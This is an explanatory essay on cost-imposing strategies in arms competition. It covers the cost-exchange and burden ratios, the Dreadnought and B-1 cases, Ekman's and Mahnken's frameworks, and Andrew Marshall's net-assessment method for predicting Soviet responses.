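# Cost-imposing strategies: trying to exhaust a rival through arms competition

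## What it means to make a rival overspend

A cost-imposing strategy is a peacetime choice of weapons, deployments or announcements by which one side, the initiator, tries to make a rival, the target, bear larger costs than its own. Costs are usually measured in money, but they can also include engineers, factory space, time and political trouble at home. Most writing on the subject comes from American defence circles and concerns either the Soviet Union in the 1970s and 1980s or China since about 2010.

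Suppose two hostile countries share a 5,000-kilometre border, and one spends $5 billion on fifty bombers that fly too low for ordinary radar to detect. Because the bombers could cross anywhere, the other country needs new radars, missiles and crews along the whole border to keep them out, at a cost of $30 billion. In this invented example, the defender has spent six times as much as its rival without any fighting.

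The American B-1 bomber is the closest real example. Andrew Krepinevich and two colleagues at the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, a Washington think tank, argued that it pushed the Soviet military into air defences "at the expense of offensive capabilities", as Foreign Policy's *CSBA Strategists Explain How a Weapon Can Help You Win* (2012) reported. The B-1 was itself very expensive, so showing that it was a bargain requires comparing what both sides spent. It also requires showing that the Soviets built those defences because of the B-1, and they had been building defences against American bombers since the early years of the Cold War.

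In *Winning the Peace Through Cost Imposition* (2014), Ekman, a US Air Force colonel then at the Brookings Institution, places cost imposition at the far end of a range of responses to a rival's new strength. At the near end, a state does not respond and saves its money. Next it competes, and then it competes efficiently, by buying the same capability for less or using it better. At the far end, it provokes a response that hurts the rival more than it hurts the state. Ekman considers this the best outcome available, but a rare one.

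Ekman came to the subject of cost imposition after losing an argument in a Pentagon budget review. He was comparing two fighter programmes, one plainly better on capability and cost, when a colleague defended the weaker one because it would "impose costs" on an adversary. Ekman did not understand the phrase, had no reply, and gave way. People can use the phrase to justify almost any expensive weapon unless they have to name the response they expect and what that response will cost.

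It can also be hard to tell which side is imposing costs on the other. The US Air Force's Air University page *Cost Imposition in Strategic Competition and PRC Views of U.S. Systems* draws on a 2026 thesis by Commander Andrea Bellavia, who argues that American aircraft carriers have driven China to invest hugely in weapons to keep them away. She proposes dispersing the fleet so that China has to commit large numbers of its most expensive anti-ship missiles. But a carrier is about the most expensive thing a navy can buy, and one could as easily say that China's missiles impose costs on the United States. Some American officers have said so, including the commander of Pacific Air Forces, quoted by Ekman, who declared in 2013 that his command was "losing the cost imposition fight" with China in air and missile defence.

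### Attrition, deterrence and the unplanned arms race

Making a rival overspend partly resembles attrition in war. Stefan Possony, a Vienna-born strategist who had advised US Air Force intelligence, described attrition in an article for the U.S. Naval Institute (1970): each side gradually cuts down the other's force and hopes that the enemy's shrinks faster than its own. Relative losses matter in peacetime competition too, and Possony's warning that an attacker may strain himself more than the enemy also applies. But in peacetime neither side destroys the other's forces. The target chooses to spend, and it ends up with more weapons than it had before. If war breaks out anyway, the initiator may face an enemy that it provoked into arming better.

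Deterrence means preventing an act by threatening a punishment, or a failure, that outweighs the gain. It succeeds when the rival does nothing. The bombers in the example deter if the neighbour decides not to invade, and they impose costs only if the neighbour buys radars. The same aircraft can do both, and strategists do not separate the two as sharply as the definitions do. Thomas Mahnken, a historian of strategy who later headed Krepinevich's think tank, has done the most to define the term "cost-imposing strategy". In *Small States Have Options Too*, Mahnken (2016) counts deterrence among the possible effects of such a strategy, reasoning that a threatening act can become too expensive to be worth trying.

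Cost imposition is hardest to distinguish from an unplanned arms race. Two frightened governments can respond to each other's purchases for twenty years and both end up poorer, though neither wanted the other to spend more. Their military budgets may look exactly as they would under a cost-imposing strategy. Telling the two apart requires evidence that someone chose a weapon or deployment at least partly because of the response it would provoke.

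Ekman's account of HMS *Dreadnought*, the battleship with which Britain made every older one obsolete in 1906, shows how weak the evidence for cost imposition can be. Some historians credit Britain with a cost-imposing victory over Germany between 1900 and 1914. Rival navies did stop their building programmes, and Germany had to redesign the Kiel Canal to let the larger ships through. But Britain had the biggest fleet of the old kind, and retired 150 ships that its own reforms had made useless. The replacements cost up to 30 percent more than the class before them, and at least one later assessment concluded that Britain and Germany had put equivalent resources into naval modernization. Whether the Admiralty built the ship to make Germany spend is a separate question. Ekman complains that histories of cost imposition tend to collect only the successes, and sometimes leave it unclear whether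 those successes were planned or only noticed afterwards.

### Four families of competitive strategy

Cost imposition is one kind of competitive strategy, a long-term plan that uses one's own lasting strengths against a rival's lasting weaknesses. Mahnken, following the strategist Bradford Lee, divides competitive strategies into four types.

- Denial tries to convince a rival that it cannot get what it wants by force. Phillip Karber, whom Mahnken cites, argued that a fairly small number of advanced anti-tank missiles would let the Baltic states do this against Russia.
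- Cost imposition tries to convince a rival that it could go on only at a prohibitive price, so that accommodation looks better.
- An attack on the rival's strategy draws the rival into defeating itself. Where a campaign of coercion depends on deniability, for instance, journalists and commercial satellite images can expose it, and the aggressor must then either stop or act openly at greater risk.
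- An attack on the rival's political system works on divisions among its leaders until they face collapse or make concessions.

*A Framework for Examining Long-Term Strategic Competition Between Major Powers* (Mahnken, 2017) describes the four strategies as distinct but not mutually exclusive, and Mahnken has himself classified the same examples in different ways. In 2016 his examples of cost imposition included AirLand Battle, a doctrine for striking deep behind Soviet front lines, and the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), the missile-defence research programme that President Reagan announced in March 1983. A year later he classified AirLand Battle as an attack on a rival's strategy, because it shook Soviet confidence in the Soviets' preferred war plan, and SDI as an attack on a political system, because its announcement set off a quarrel among Soviet leaders.

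I don't think this is carelessness, because the families classify moves by how a strategist expects them to work, and one weapon can work in several ways. But it does make "SDI worked" ambiguous, since someone could believe that the programme split the Soviet leadership and still doubt that it cost the Soviet Union much money.

### Three aims under one name

The term "cost imposition" is similarly ambiguous. People use it for at least three aims, which I will call diversion, persuasion and exhaustion.

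Diversion means steering a rival's money into things that do little harm. A rouble spent on a radar on the Arctic coast, for example, cannot be spent on a missile aimed at Chicago. Persuasion means convincing the rival's leaders that a contest is not worth the cost, so that they drop it or bargain. Mahnken writes that a cost-imposing strategy may dissuade a competitor or channel it into wasteful or inoffensive activity. Exhaustion means making the rival spend so much that its economy, and perhaps its government, weakens or breaks.

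The differences show up in the military burden, which is military spending as a share of total output. A country that produces 100 units a year and spends 15 of them on its armed forces has a burden of 15 percent. Diversion can succeed completely by moving 3 of those units from missiles to radars, which leaves the burden at 15 percent. Successful persuasion may well lower it. Exhaustion requires the burden to rise and stay high, at 20 or 25 percent, say, so that the armed forces take resources that would otherwise have gone into household goods or new factories. With fewer new factories the country grows more slowly, so ten years later the same army takes a larger share of its output than it would have otherwise.

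The aims of persuading a rival to stop competing and exhausting it can conflict. If the target decides that the initiator's new weapon makes the contest hopeless and quits, an initiator who wanted to persuade it has succeeded, but one who wanted to exhaust it has failed, because the target has saved its money. Likewise, an initiator who is happy to see a rival waste money on radars has no reason to persuade it to stop.

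Total mobilization is the extreme of exhaustion, in which nearly all output beyond bare upkeep goes to the contest. Upkeep here means feeding and housing the people and replacing machines as they wear out. If upkeep takes 60 of the country's 100 units, total mobilization means that the contest gets close to 40. A country's burden alone is not enough to determine how near it is to this limit. A richer country with the same upkeep and an output of 200 could also carry a burden of 40 percent, or 80 units, and still have 60 units left over. The definition applies to anything that controls resources and needs upkeep, including rival AI systems.

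Most people who have written about cost imposition as a method, or tried to practise it, wanted to divert or persuade a rival. Caspar Weinberger, Reagan's secretary of defense, told Congress in 1987 that competitive strategies were meant to make the Soviets "perform less efficiently or effectively" (quoted in Ekman). Mahnken set out his framework in the primer *Cost-Imposing Strategies* (2014), and a Japanese review by 葛西 (2020) gives its definition as a set of strategies that states pursue in peacetime for limited political aims. Mahnken writes more bluntly in a 2016 article that competitive strategies "do not seek the overthrow of an adversary".

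He then adds that the American strategy against the Soviet Union succeeded beyond the wildest imaginings of its supporters. This is useful evidence about intention, because he concedes that the collapse was more than anyone had planned for. He also assumes that the strategy did a good deal to bring the collapse about, which historians dispute. Diversion is an ordinary part of military planning, so the dispute is over exhaustion: whether the United States attempted it, whether Soviet spending rose in response, and whether any such rise contributed much to the end of the Soviet state.

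### The idea before the 1980s

Well before Reagan took office, some people wanted to exhaust a rival through arms competition, or at least described it as an option. The clearest example is *The Strategy of Technology* (1970), by Possony, the Air Force colonel Francis Kane, and the writer and engineer Jerry Pournelle. Under its doctrine, a country uses its lead in technology to build weapons good enough and numerous enough to intimidate its opponents, or to damage their economies by forcing them to spend limited resources on countermeasures. The book reportedly became required reading at American service academies and war colleges later in the Cold War.

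Two things limit what one can conclude from *The Strategy of Technology*. It was drafted between 1968 and 1970, when the outcome of the Cold War was still in doubt, and revised for years afterwards (Isegoria, *The Strategy of Technology and Project Management*, 2007), so a passage from a later edition is weak evidence of what its authors thought in 1970. And the "Technological War" that they wanted the United States to win was about more than money. In Possony's article for the U.S. Naval Institute, published the same year as the book, a state loses without a battle when it is "outarmed so conclusively that it is reduced to choosing between surrender and destruction". Bankruptcy plays no part in this. One manoeuvre he recommends is to get the rival to accept obsolete weapons and partly disarm, which would have it spending too little. An initiator cannot easily pursue that and exhaustion against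 the same rival at once.

The book shows that the idea of impoverishing an opponent was in print, under the names of men with Air Force connections, a decade before the Reagan buildup. Only the papers and decisions of officials who controlled budgets can show whether they acted on it.

The rivalry in question was between the United States and the Soviet Union. Each could destroy the other with nuclear weapons even after suffering a first strike, so neither could expect to settle matters by war, and much of the contest was over what each side built. The United States had a much larger economy and stronger technology. *Cold War Computer Arms Race* retells a 1983 conversation between Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, chief of the Soviet general staff, and Leslie Gelb, an American journalist and former official. As Gelb recalled it in 1992, Ogarkov told him that Soviet weapons could not equal the quality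 of American ones for a generation or two. Although this was a private remark, recalled nine years later, from a general who was pressing his own government for more modern weapons, Ogarkov was in a position to know.

The two governments had by then agreed to limit competition in missile defence. In May 1972 President Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which let each country defend two sites with at most 100 interceptors at each. A 1974 protocol cut this to one site. The treaty was meant partly to save money, because if one side built a shield, the other could add warheads until some got through, and both would keep spending. The treaty also barred defending a whole national territory and testing interceptors based in space. It stayed in force until the United States withdrew in 2002, so it was an obstacle to SDI, which Reagan presented in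 1983 as a way to make nuclear missiles useless.

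## The arithmetic: who pays more, and how anyone could tell

The 1972 treaty rested on a comparison of costs, between extra warheads and the interceptors needed to stop them. The same kind of comparison works for any move in an arms competition. Its usual form is the cost-exchange ratio, *r*, which divides what the target spends in response by what the initiator spent to provoke it:

*r* = target's induced spending ÷ initiator's spending

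The ratio *r*, which was 6 in the invented border example, is a guide for the initiator, not for the target deciding whether to respond. Someone once asked Thomas Schelling, an economist who shaped much American thinking on nuclear deterrence, whether he would buy a $100 nylon vest to stop a five-cent bullet. In *The Strategy of Inflicting Costs*, Schelling (1967) answers that anyone who treasures his life buys the vest. The ratio of 2,000 to 1 matters to the person buying the bullet, who can impose a large cost very cheaply.

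A dollar is a smaller sacrifice for a large economy than for a small one, so it helps to compare how far each side's military burden rises. The initiator's burden goes up by its spending divided by its output, and the target's by its induced spending divided by its own output. Dividing the target's rise by the initiator's gives the burden ratio, *b*:

*b* = *r* × (initiator's output ÷ target's output)

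Suppose the initiator's economy produces 100 units a year and the target's produces 50. The initiator spends 1 unit on a new weapon, and the target spends 0.8 units to counter it. The initiator has spent more than the target, so *r* is only 0.8. But its burden has risen by 1 percentage point and the target's by 1.6 points, so *b* is 1.6. Against a rival with an economy half as large, the initiator breaks even on burden when *r* is 0.5, so it can spend two dollars to make the rival spend one and strain both economies equally.

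Ekman notes that the United States could sustain a losing exchange with a small country indefinitely by outspending it. He does not count this as cost imposition because the larger side is not drawing the smaller one into a bad choice.

### What the target would have spent anyway

Both ratios depend on how much of the target's spending the initiator's weapon induced. Suppose the target in the example had already planned to spend 0.4 of its 0.8 units because its old radars were wearing out. The weapon then induced only the other 0.4, which raises the target's burden by 0.8 points. The initiator's burden still rises by 1 point, so it loses the exchange. Both countries' published budgets are the same in either case. With these outputs, the initiator loses if the target would have spent more than 0.3 of the 0.8 units anyway.

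Nobody can observe what a country would have spent if its rival had acted differently. An analyst can estimate this by extending the target's earlier spending trend or finding its plans from before the initiator's move, but plans change for many reasons. Ekman raises this doubt even about the Soviet air defences that American bombers supposedly provoked, because the command that ran them was powerful enough to have won the money anyway.

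The initiator's spending also has to be compared with what it would have spent anyway. Between 1995 and 2010, by Ekman's count, the Chinese air force retired 3,500 aircraft and bought 399 modern fighters and at least 250 improved older models, while the US Air Force retired about 970 fighters and bought 266. Ekman thinks this may have been a cost-imposition success for the United States, but he also says that China had no influence on the American retirements and only a partial influence on the purchases. If the United States would have bought most of those 266 fighters regardless, it spent almost nothing on imposing costs. In that case *r* is enormous only because its denominator is close to zero, which is a sign that no strategy was involved.

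Money that is new to one programme may also have come from another part of the military budget. If the target pays for 0.8 units of radars by cancelling 0.8 units of tanks, its military burden does not rise, and the *b* of 1.6 is wrong. Schelling wrote his paper in response to the economist Frederic Scherer, who had argued that weighing one's own costs against an enemy's made sense only when the enemy's military resources were fixed or when the arms race was a "game of economic ruin". These two cases match diversion and exhaustion fairly closely. With a fixed budget, the radars leave the target with fewer tanks, but if the budget can grow, the target's households may pay for the radars instead, and the initiator faces as many tanks as before.

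Ekman concludes from this that an arms control agreement capping both sides' military budgets would make cost imposition more effective, because the target would have to weaken one force to strengthen another. That holds when the aim is to divert the rival's spending, but the cap would hinder an initiator who wanted to exhaust its rival, because the rival's budget would need to be free to grow.

### Where the account starts and stops

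Even with perfect knowledge of the baseline, someone has to decide which costs to count, and from when. Ekman gives the example of fighter aircraft. The Soviet Union fielded the MiG-23 and MiG-27 in 1970 and 1975, the United States responded with the F-15 and F-16 in 1976 and 1978, and the Soviet Union responded in turn with the MiG-29 and Su-27 in 1983 and 1985. Counting from 1970 makes the Soviet Union the initiator and the American fighters the induced spending, while counting from 1976 reverses the roles.

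The purchase price of a fighter is also only part of its cost, which includes crews, maintenance, bases, tankers to refuel it in the air and command aircraft to direct it. Many of these serve several purposes, and some of the relevant spending on both sides is secret. In 2012 the United States spent $646 billion on defence, or 4.2 percent of its output, and China spent about $180 billion, or roughly 2 percent. Ekman cites an estimate that only 35 percent of the American budget, or 1.5 percent of output, went to forces that the United States could use in a conflict with China. As a share of output, the American burden was therefore about twice China's if one counts forces meant for the Middle East and Europe, and about three-quarters of China's if one does not.

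Ekman judges fighters favourably, but he finds the case for them weaker when he counts a wider range of costs. Chinese missiles can hit the airfields from which American fighters would fly. If the comparison includes those missiles, it must also include American air defences for the bases and the extra tankers needed to operate from farther away. Schelling had described the general problem decades earlier. A narrow comparison is easy to add up but misses the effects on the rest of the rival's forces, which are what the initiator is trying to bring about. A comparison that includes everything becomes a question of which country has the better overall strategy, and a separate tally of costs no longer adds anything.

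### HMS Dreadnought as an accounting problem

Most of these difficulties appear in the case of HMS *Dreadnought*. Ekman credits Britain with a cost-imposing victory over Germany, citing *Strategy in Austerity* (Krepinevich, Chin and Harrison, 2012), a study of how dominant powers with shrinking resources have tried to hold their position. The claim looks strong if one counts only German spending. But a 1991 report by the defence contractor SAIC put the two countries' outlays level. Taken at face value, that estimate makes *r* about 1. The two economies were roughly the same size by 1913, so *b* was also near 1.

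Those figures treat all of Germany's naval modernization as a response to Britain's, but some of it was not. *Arms, Economics and British Strategy* (2007) records that in 1900, six years before *Dreadnought* entered service, the German parliament passed a law providing for a larger fleet. Removing whatever Germany would have spent under that law pushes the ratio below 1. The same book records that Germany clearly became Britain's main naval rival in the aftermath of the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05. British designers were already working on the new battleship by then, so they are less likely to have planned it around the German budget, though this argument does not apply to later ships of the type.

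Ekman treats the lost usefulness of the 150 ships that Britain retired as a cost of the new design, but Britain had already paid for those ships and could not get the money back. The ratio should instead include the cost of replacing them sooner than Britain otherwise would have. Adding the price of the old ships to the price of the new ones would count the same loss twice. Other navies were also moving towards similar battleships, so much of the old fleet would have become obsolete even if Britain had waited.

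Germany's greater loss may have been in soldiers. According to the SAIC report, the fleet that Germany began building around 1900 left it with two fewer army corps, and those corps might have made a difference in the trenches of the First World War. This was an advantage for Britain, but *Dreadnought* did not cause it, because Germany had chosen to build the fleet several years earlier.

### What a ratio leaves out

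The German army corps show that what a target gives up can matter more than what it spends. Schelling used an example to show how loosely the two are connected. A rival wants fifty of its missiles to survive an attack. It can buy a hundred partly protected missiles at $1 each, half of which would survive, or fifty fully protected ones at $2.20 each. It buys the hundred for $100. The initiator then develops a device that would let it destroy three-quarters of the partly protected missiles. The cheapest way for the rival to keep fifty survivors is now to buy the fully protected type instead, which costs $110.

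The device imposed a cost of only $10 on the rival, so *r* is below 1 if the device cost more than that to develop. But the rival now has fifty missiles it could use in a first strike, instead of a hundred. Schelling thinks this reduction is worth far more to the initiator than the $10.

He then adds a cheap, unprotected missile, a quarter of which would survive an attack whether or not the initiator has the device. The rival would need two hundred of these. At 57 cents each they cost $114, so it still chooses the fifty protected missiles. At 53 cents they cost $106, so it buys two hundred, and the initiator has paid to double the force that could strike it first. The four-cent difference in price separates a good outcome, with an imposed cost of $10, from a disastrous one, with an imposed cost of $6. The initiator could not recognize the danger from either figure.

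Imposed cost also rises only up to a point as the target's defences become more expensive. If a countermeasure is too ineffective for its price, the target won't buy it, *r* falls to zero, and the initiator gains nothing. An initiator interested in diversion therefore wants the countermeasure to be cheap enough that the target will buy it but expensive enough to strain the target's budget.

Some burdens are hard to measure in money. A country with a thousand good radar engineers cannot buy a thousand more this year, so a project that ties up half of them leaves fewer for other work, a loss their salaries don't capture. Learning also takes time. Ekman points out that the Chinese air force had seen no significant combat since 1958 and still relied on central control of its pilots, so buying stealth fighters would require it to change how it trained, flew and maintained its aircraft. He calls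 this a drain on "organizational capital", a term he takes from the political scientist Michael Horowitz.

Lost political support is another such cost, and imposing it can backfire on the initiator. If military spending took a growing share of China's output, Ekman writes, public discontent might put pressure on the Communist Party. The party might ignore the discontent, or use it in a way that made war with the United States more likely. In that case the strategy would have imposed costs on China without achieving its larger purpose.

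Of the things the two ratios leave out, forgone growth matters most to anyone trying to exhaust a rival. Suppose the target pays for its induced spending by cutting factory construction by 0.4 units a year for ten years. It ends up with 4 units less of factories than it would have had. If each unit of factories adds 0.1 units of output a year, its annual output is then 0.4 units lower. That loss is as large as the annual spending that caused it, and would continue even if the spending stopped. If the initiator paid for its weapon out of household consumption, its households would be poorer but it would have no fewer factories. The two ratios are the same wherever the money came from. Ekman does not estimate forgone growth, and doing so would require knowing which spending the weapons displaced.

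### Ekman's framework

Ekman compares hardship as well as money. His "hardship differential" is the gap between the hardship a move causes the target and the hardship it causes the initiator, "fiscal or otherwise". A strategy counts as cost-imposing when this gap favours the initiator.

*Applying Cost Imposition Strategies against China* (Ekman, 2015), a condensed version of his study, lists five positions on his spectrum of responses: acquiescence, accepted competition, efficient competition, competitive strategy and cost imposition. A contest's position depends on how much military advantage the state gains relative to the cost or hardship it bears. Ekman thinks most military rivalries involve accepted or efficient competition. Even acquiescence involves a sacrifice, since countries that rely on American nuclear weapons instead of building their own save a great deal of money but give up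 some independence.

The scheme's weakness is that hardship has no unit of measurement. Ekman concedes that assessing anything beyond money depends on the observer's judgement, so two careful analysts could classify the same contest differently. The scheme and his conditions for success are both more useful as lists of questions to ask before a purchase.

The rival must see itself as competing in the chosen area, or the initiator spends money and gets no response. Ekman's example is American submarines. They had a large advantage over China's and could operate freely in Chinese coastal waters, yet China was making no major investment in hunting them. The initiator also has to judge whether its move might provoke a war. Ekman, following the political scientist Samuel Huntington, considers this danger greatest at the start of an arms race. Finally, the initiator needs to know the rival's research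 well enough to rule out a surprise breakthrough that would leave the initiator worse off than before.

The remaining conditions concern the initiator's own side. A cost-imposing programme may need fifteen or twenty years to work, so it has to survive many rounds of budget cuts. Allies have to deliver what they promise, and the initiator should consider how the rival's response will affect them. Ekman argues that America's competition with China made East Asia more dangerous for American allies. Several of China's neighbours responded to its buildup with their own, and the cost of these should be counted too.

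Ekman faults the histories for collecting successes and says their figures are also incomplete. Failures are missing partly because secretaries of defence do not report them to Congress. They are also hard to recognize, because a weapon that provoked no costly response looks like any other weapon unless someone wrote down beforehand what it was supposed to provoke. Nobody can therefore tell from the histories whether ten known successes came from ten attempts or a hundred.

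### Estimating the response in advance

A group at the Air Force Institute of Technology, the US Air Force's graduate school, has tried to develop a systematic way of writing the expectation down first. In *Development and Analysis of Military Cost-Imposing Actions*, Batt, Blatchford and colleagues (2024) start with an action by the initiator, such as deploying a system with new technology, that makes the target less effective in a projected military campaign. They then look for responses, either a different mix of forces or a new strategy, that would restore the target's original effectiveness, and estimate what these would cost in budgets and resources over an extended period. They divide the cost of a response by the cost of the action, and count the action as a viable cost-imposing action if the ratio is above 1.

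In an invented example, a new missile costs the initiator $10 billion over twenty years and cuts the target's chance of winning a particular campaign from 60 percent to 45 percent. The target could get back to 60 percent with $16 billion of extra aircraft, $7 billion of jamming equipment, or $2 billion of retraining in new tactics. The ratios of the target's cost to the initiator's are 1.6, 0.7 and 0.2. The target would spend more than the initiator only if it bought aircraft, and a sensible target will prefer the cheapest response that works. The result therefore depends on how completely analysts list the target's possible responses, and leaving out retraining would make the missile look better than it is.

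The estimate of effectiveness also depends on assumptions about a war that may never happen. War on the Rocks, a website on defence policy, describes one Pentagon computer model that searches millions of possible force structures for promising combinations and another that simulates whole campaigns in detail. Such models can compare forces under stated assumptions, but they cannot show which campaign the rival is preparing for. If its generals care more about a different war, the new missile may not worry them.

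The threshold of 1 does not account for the relative size of the two economies. If the target's economy is half the size of the initiator's, the $7 billion of jamming equipment gives a burden ratio of 1.4, so the procedure would reject a move that strains the target more than the initiator. If the target's economy is three times the size of the initiator's, a ratio of 1.6 passes the test but gives a burden ratio of about 0.5.

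The procedure addresses the baseline problem by estimating only the cost of the response that would offset one particular action, leaving out the rest of the target's budget. But it assumes the target will want to restore exactly the position it had before. A real government might accept being weaker, overreact, or use the occasion to buy something it had wanted for years.

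## Predicting the rival's reaction: Andrew Marshall's method

A government may respond to a new weapon quite differently from how an analyst would advise. Andrew Marshall spent much of his career trying to predict what the Soviet government would actually do. In 1949 he joined the RAND Corporation, a California research institute that worked mainly for the US Air Force. From 1973 to 2015 he directed the Office of Net Assessment, a Pentagon think tank that compares the military strength of the United States and its rivals.

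### Why large organizations are predictable

In the 1950s many American analysts expected the Soviet Union to build long-range bombers and missiles as fast as it could, because that is what they would have done in its place. According to Balzer's *Knowing Your Enemy* (2024), the Soviet military instead bought few intercontinental weapons and many shorter-range ones, and until the early 1960s it spent more on air defence than on strategic offensive forces.

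Marshall and his RAND colleague Joseph Loftus looked for the explanation in how Soviet institutions made decisions. *Casting Net Assessment* (Schutte 2015), a biography for which Marshall gave interviews, traces their approach to research on business firms. Herbert Simon and James March had argued that managers have limited information, so they rarely find the best course of action and settle for one that is good enough. March and Richard Cyert added that a firm's choices emerge from conflicts between groups inside it, each with its own interests.

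If this is also true of armies, an outsider can make rough forecasts without knowing what the leaders think. When a defence ministry has given its air-defence branch a fifth of the budget for ten years, the best first guess for next year is about a fifth, whatever the other side has built. In 1963 Marshall and Loftus concluded that Soviet forces had developed in this way, through decisions inside a bureaucracy rather than an overall design by a small group of planners.

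When a Pentagon official asked Marshall in 1967 how to forecast Soviet reactions to changes in American forces, Marshall developed four propositions. First, the interests of the separate parts of a military strongly influence what a country buys. Second, Soviet secrecy makes that influence stronger than in Western countries. Third, parts of the Soviet military try to keep their shares of the budget, and are fairly successful. Fourth, the mechanics of budgeting substantially affect the result. These propositions are useful for guessing what Soviet forces would look like if the United States did nothing new. They are much less useful for estimating how much a new American weapon would change those forces, which is the estimate a country needs when trying to exhaust its rival.

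Marshall's view put him at odds with Robert McNamara, the secretary of defence for most of the 1960s, who thought that each side's buildup triggered the other's. McNamara capped American missile forces and expected the Soviets to show similar restraint. The Soviets overtook the United States in land-based intercontinental missiles in 1969, and by 1975 they had 1,572, while the American ceiling was 1,054. Balzer quotes a former Soviet official, Vitalii Kataev, who blamed the Soviet buildup on an "internal arms race" in the country's defence industry.

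Kataev's account supports Marshall's belief that domestic causes mattered more than American moves. But the buildup is a problem for anyone forecasting from past habits. The Soviet military had neglected intercontinental missiles for years, then built more of them than the United States in about a decade. Balzer attributes the change to the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 and to technical breakthroughs. An analyst who projected Soviet habits forward from 1961 would have missed the buildup, which took less time than the fifteen or twenty years Marshall's method would later try to cover.

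### The 1972 report

In April 1972 Marshall set out his approach in *Long-Term Competition with the Soviets*, a RAND report for the Air Force that the government did not fully declassify until 2010. Its summary, available in German as RAND's *Langfristiger Wettbewerb mit den Sowjets* (1972), begins with the claim that the United States was in a long strategic arms competition with the Soviet Union and would remain in it whatever the ongoing arms control talks produced. Marshall thought the competition was essentially unavoidable, though the United States could influence its character through agreements and still more through its own conduct. He considered the usual view that the two arsenals were closely coupled either demonstrably false or highly doubtful. The more serious classified studies had found slower and more complicated interactions.

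Marshall also stressed that both sides were short of resources. The Soviet Union had overtaken the United States in the size of its strategic forces, and apparently in spending on them. American planners had a roughly fixed budget, but still analysed their forces as they had when the United States was far ahead, and paid for costly protection against unlikely dangers. Marshall feared that ever-rising prices could drive the United States out of the competition.

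Andre (1990), in *New Competitive Strategies Tools and Methodologies*, a history written for the Pentagon office that later tried to apply these ideas, writes that under this approach officials should ask what strategy would suit a part of the competition before deciding on a particular weapon for it. They would have to identify the technologies in which the United States led, the problems the Soviets had, and the fields in which the United States could save money by letting the Soviets lead. In a passage Balzer quotes in English, Marshall recommended "the steering of the strategic arms competition" into areas of American advantage.

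One of Marshall's examples concerned weapons accurate enough to destroy hardened targets, such as missiles in concrete silos. A country facing them may have to buy expensive protection or retire the threatened missiles, losing much of what it invested in them. If the United States chose not to build such weapons in the hope that the Soviets would do the same, but the Soviets built them anyway, only the United States would bear these costs.

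Imposing costs had a limited role in this scheme. Marshall thought the United States could probably, to some extent, make the Soviet Union spend more in certain areas, diverting money from more threatening uses. His colleague James Schlesinger, an economist who became secretary of defence in 1973, was more ambitious. Marshall later recalled, in a passage Balzer quotes, that Schlesinger had come to RAND thinking that "the object was outlasting the Soviets", as well as getting them to spend on less threatening things. Schlesinger also suspected that Soviet military spending might be unsustainable in the long run. His idea was closer to a strategy of exhaustion, but it stopped short of a plan to make the Soviet Union collapse.

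Marshall continued this line of work in the Pentagon and in 1976 wrote a paper on it with James Roche, a colleague. In an undated conversation excerpted on Bookmate, a reading site, he said he had been reacting against the Pentagon's practice of justifying its spending as a counter to Soviet spending, which led American choices to follow Soviet strengths and ignore Soviet weaknesses. He said the Pentagon had a plan for fighting a war but none for competing over the long term.

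Marshall's approach borrowed heavily from Harvard Business School, whose faculty were developing ideas about how a large company should compete. In *Long-term military competition, past, present, and future*, Shishko (1979) distinguished this business approach from one based on microeconomics, especially game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on what others choose. A game theorist usually asks what a rival with given aims would do if it calculated well, whereas Marshall asked what a particular rival tended to do. Shishko thought future research might combine the two approaches.

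### Planning three moves ahead

Andre describes the method as the Pentagon practised it from 1986. Planners first choose a specific opponent and look for an enduring American strength to set against one of that opponent's enduring weaknesses. "Enduring" means lasting fifteen to twenty years or more beyond the current defence programme. A weak Soviet electronics industry might qualify, but a shortage of spare parts would not, because Moscow could fix it within a few years.

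Planners then look for what the opponent is already disposed to do. They try to provoke a response that fits the opponent's values and interests, since one that goes against them is harder to predict. The Pentagon's guidelines also say that the best opponent is a reasonably rational one. This is in tension with Marshall's work on bureaucratic habit, but either habit or calculation can make a rival predictable. When the two would lead to different responses, planners have to guess which will prevail.

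The method centres on a sequence of at least three moves: an American action, the Soviet response and the American counter-response. Stopping after two can give the wrong answer. In an invented example, the initiator spends 10 units on a bomber. The target has a 60 percent chance of buying radars for 15 units, a 30 percent chance of building offensive missiles for 8, and a 10 percent chance of doing nothing. Its expected spending is 11.4 units, a cost-exchange ratio of 1.14, so after two moves the bomber seems worth building.

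But the initiator will have to respond too. If the target buys radars, the initiator needs jamming equipment costing 2 units. If the target builds missiles, the initiator must spend 12 units protecting its own bases. These responses add an expected 4.8 units to the initiator's costs and lower the ratio to 0.77, which means the initiator now expects to spend more than the target.

| | Poor knowledge of the target | Good knowledge of the target |
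|---|---|---|
| Chance of radars / missiles / nothing | 60% / 30% / 10% | 90% / 5% / 5% |
| Target's expected spending | 11.4 | 13.9 |
| Initiator's expected spending, two moves | 10 | 10 |
| Initiator's expected spending, three moves | 14.8 | 12.4 |
| Ratio after three moves | 0.77 | 1.12 |

The bomber and prices are the same in the right-hand column. The only change is that the initiator has good reason to think the target will buy radars, perhaps because a powerful air-defence service has been asking for them. That makes the bomber worthwhile again, so good intelligence about the target's habits is worth more here than a modest improvement in the aircraft.

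The guidelines treat every advantage as temporary, lasting only until the opponent responds. An initiator can lengthen that time by revealing a weapon when reacting is most inconvenient for the opponent, such as just after it has set a multi-year budget. It can also time several actions so that the opponent cannot fully answer one before the next arrives. These tactics depend on surprise and timely intelligence.

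Finally, planners hedge. Marshall wrote in a draft memorandum that Soviet responses would be highly uncertain, and that the United States should develop robust options and choose among them as the responses became clearer. In the invented example, planners might have the jamming equipment designed early but buy it only if the radars appear. Hedging does not mean insuring against every possibility, which the 1972 report had criticized. Marshall recommended Bayesian methods, which revise probabilities as evidence arrives, to help planners decide which risks deserved money.

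### Bombers and Soviet air defence

American bombers became the standard example of the method. The Soviet Union was inclined to spend on air defence for reasons that had little to do with cost. Its leaders remembered the German invasion of 1941 and the bombing of Moscow, and from 1948 the country had a separate air-defence service with its own commanders and budget. According to Balzer, air defence took 15 percent of Soviet military spending in the 1960s, when the United States was cutting back its own air defences because they could not stop intercontinental missiles. McNamara called the Soviet effort "the greatest single military error in the world".

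The Soviet air-defence effort continued. Lepingwell (1988), in *Organizational and Bureaucratic Politics in Soviet Defense Decisionmaking*, counts over 9,000 surface-to-air missiles, some 2,200 interceptor aircraft and 10,000 radars. The air-defence service was the second largest in manpower in the 1970s, and it received a larger share of the budget than the force operating the Soviet Union's land-based nuclear missiles.

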